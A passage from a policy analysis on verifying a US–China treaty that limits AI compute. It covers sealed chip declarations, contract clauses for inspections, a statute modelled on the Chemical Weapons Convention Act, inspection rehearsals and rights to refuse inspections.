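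A sealed list can still be false. Harack and colleagues warn that if nobody outside the government chooses which entries to open, a lie might stay hidden until it no longer mattered. A state would probably prefer to open its least sensitive sites first, so a lottery would be fairer. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state without a treaty partner could use a public random number generator to choose missile silos, then show satellites that the chosen silos were empty.

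Inspectors might even be able to use newer cryptography to verify a total without opening any entries. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes checking sealed warhead records against a treaty's limits with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. A similar proof could show that a country's sealed entries add up to 1.5 million chips, but it would prove only that officials had added their figures correctly. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to learn whether the figures were true.

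Sealing lets a state disclose its secrets later, but in either country the officials who control those secrets must still approve their release, because opening an entry reveals the same secret as an ordinary declaration would. Filing the code should be fairly easy to authorise, though it is unclear whether US officials would treat the code itself as classified. If Congress banned classified information from AI declarations, officials could still lawfully file a sealed list, but opening it would be illegal.

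A statute could reduce this risk by authorising the opening of the sealed lists in advance, on a fixed schedule. A later president might still refuse to open them, but the other side would know exactly which promise he had broken. Delay also makes approval easier, since a three-year-old chip count reveals much less than a current one, but this also makes the count less useful to the other side. States would have to file a new sealed list every few months to keep up with new chips.

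### Keeping AI sites away from military bases

Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from places too sensitive for visitors, because an inspector learns little from walking past racks of chips but could learn a great deal from walking past an advanced weapon. The CWC's rules on sampling outside the perimeter give a further reason. If a data centre were in the middle of a base, inspectors would be taking those samples on the base.

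Separating a data centre from the rest of a military site needs no treaty or statute. The Defense Department and China's Central Military Commission decide where to put their own computers, and could give an existing data centre its own fence, gate and power meter. In China, this might also mean that the strictest rules on military facilities no longer apply to some sites.

American policy, however, is moving away from separating data centres from military sites. The Army's planned data centres at Fort Bliss and Dugway would put largely commercial computing on military land. The Army has reasons to prefer its bases, which have spare land and armed guards to protect valuable models. It could still write inspection routes into new leases before the developers start building. Separation also helps only where the secret is in the data centre's surroundings. The NSA's data centre in Utah would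 be no easier to open to inspectors if it stood in an empty field, because the agency wants to hide the computers themselves.

### Contract clauses for government cloud work

Agencies could include a clause in their cloud contracts that requires the company to report the chips it has reserved for the agency and to admit treaty inspectors to the data halls that house them. This would remove the Fourth Amendment obstacle at the sites where it causes the most difficulty, and agencies could adopt the clause through procurement rules.

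The CWC Act's ban on forced waivers of constitutional rights does not stop agencies from requiring such waivers for AI today, because the U.S. Code's *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors* forbids only waivers related to the CWC or its implementing Act. If Congress repeated the ban for AI, agencies could no longer require a waiver. They might offer extra money to companies that agreed to one, but a bonus is probably a "benefit" under the general ban in the U.S. Code's *No abridgement of constitutional rights*.

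Even then, the government could use a narrower route, the exception for checking a contractor's performance set out in FindLaw's *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors*. Under this exception, an agency that has paid for 5,000 chips can send its own staff to count them, and the government could give the count to the treaty body. China would have to trust an American count, but a sealed entry would at least stop officials from changing it later.

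Congress could instead keep the ban and exempt capacity that a company reserves for the government. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the company would give up privacy only in halls where the agency already controls the work. The clause would not bind the company's other customers or affect data centres without government contracts.

### A statute before ratification

Congress could pass the AI statute before the treaty enters into force and have it take effect on that date, to avoid another delay like the one in American companies' chemical declarations. Companies could prepare, and China could read the American terms before it ratified. The CWC Act is a useful starting point for the statute, but several of its provisions would need to change.

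| Subject | CWC Act | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | A warrant for each visit if the owner refuses | One warrant that also covers meters and cameras for a fixed, renewable period |
| Challenge inspections | Criminal warrant | Administrative warrant on specific evidence of a violation, with foreign sources kept from the company |
| Compensation | Government must disprove a plausible claim that an inspector leaked secrets | The same, with a log of everything each inspector saw |
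| Confidentiality | Protects company information | Also protects classified figures and authorises scheduled openings of sealed entries |
| Government contracts | No forced waivers | An exemption for capacity reserved for an agency |
| Refusal | President may refuse any inspection | President must offer another way to settle the concern |

The changes to warrants carry the most legal risk. A warrant that allows a camera to stay in a private building for months would be new. The Senate might also insist on criminal warrants, as it did in 1997.

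The compensation problem would be expensive to fix. Congress could limit damages for an inspector's ordinary wrongs, but the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes property. The CWC Act allows the Attorney General to sue a foreign government that refuses to repay the United States for harm done by one of its nationals on its instructions. The inspector also loses access to American exports, bank loans and landing rights for private aircraft. These threats might deter a careless inspector, but they would do little to deter a state that stood to gain a leading company's model weights.

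An AI statute should give facility agreements a larger role than the CWC Act does. These agreements settle in advance what inspectors may see at a particular site. Under Part X of the CWC's Verification Annex, during a challenge inspection at a declared site with such an agreement, the host must give unimpeded access within the agreed boundaries. At a data centre, this could avoid hours of argument during which an operator might delete files.

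Congress may not want to legislate for a treaty whose text could still change, and senators might prefer to keep the statute as a bargaining chip until the ratification vote. An early statute could also contain a provision like section 307. Including it early would be better than adding it afterwards, because negotiators could respond to it before anyone was bound.

### Rehearsing inspections

Security officials are more likely to exclude a site if they do not know what a visitor could learn there. The Defense Department has had a programme to address this problem since 1990. *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)*, a 1999 conference abstract, lists the Energy and Commerce departments, the CIA and the FBI among the programme's members and describes its workshops, security assessments and specialised training.

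The Department of Defense instruction *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) makes the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) responsible for leading the programme and sending assistance teams to military and contractor sites that ask for help. It has the NSA advise on protecting information systems, and it requires military organisations involved in arms control to have security plans that take the agreements into account. DTRA also escorts OPCW inspectors at the Defense Department's declared sites, according to DTRA's *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate*. A commercial catalogue, GlobalSpec's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2018), lists a version of the instruction dated August 2018 as active.

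The department could extend the programme to data centres with another instruction. Teams could stage mock inspections at places like El Capitan, with staff trying to work out secrets from rack layouts, cooling equipment and power readings. The results would help officials decide which sites they could safely open and give negotiators evidence about which measures to demand in the treaty.

The programme has two weaknesses for this purpose. Before its teams contact a contractor's site, they must coordinate with every part of the Defense Department that runs or funds a contract there, which could take a long time at a cloud region with dozens of military customers. Its staff also work for security officials, whose job is to prevent leaks. The mock inspections of the early 1990s showed that visitors could learn classified information. New ones might also strengthen agencies' arguments for exclusion,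 though exclusions based on test results are easier to defend than those based on guesses.

### Matching rights of refusal

Congress will probably insist that the President be able to refuse inspections, so negotiators could write that right into the treaty for both sides. The United States could then refuse an inspection without violating international law, and senators worried about inspections of the NSA would have less reason to vote against the treaty. China would lose little by agreeing, because Article 31 of its Foreign Relations Law already gives its officials grounds to refuse.

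The argument against such a right is that each government would use it at the sites the other most wanted to see. A refusal would also become weaker evidence of a violation, and the treaty could not follow Baker and colleagues' suggestion to define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The United States would probably lose more than China, since the American press, courts and Congress already reveal much about American sites, while inspections might be the only way to check some Chinese ones.

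Limits on the right to refuse inspections could reduce the damage. Harack and colleagues propose a fixed number of exemptions, at least in a treaty's early years, and note that the other side could learn something from the number and size of the exemptions. Suppose each country could refuse three challenge inspections a year, and the other could request an inspection of the same site every month. The inspectors would get in on the fourth request. But in the three months between the first request and the fourth, the hypothetical NSA cluster could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, sixty times the draft treaty's limit, and its operators could move the work elsewhere.

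A matching right therefore looks acceptable in an agreement that only requires declarations, where a refusal leaves one figure unchecked. In a treaty that limits training, an uncapped right would probably do more harm than omitting the right and accepting that a president might one day break the rules. A capped right could work if the limit on training were high and the refusing state had to offer something in return, such as letting the cleared staff count the racks or opening that site's sealed entry.
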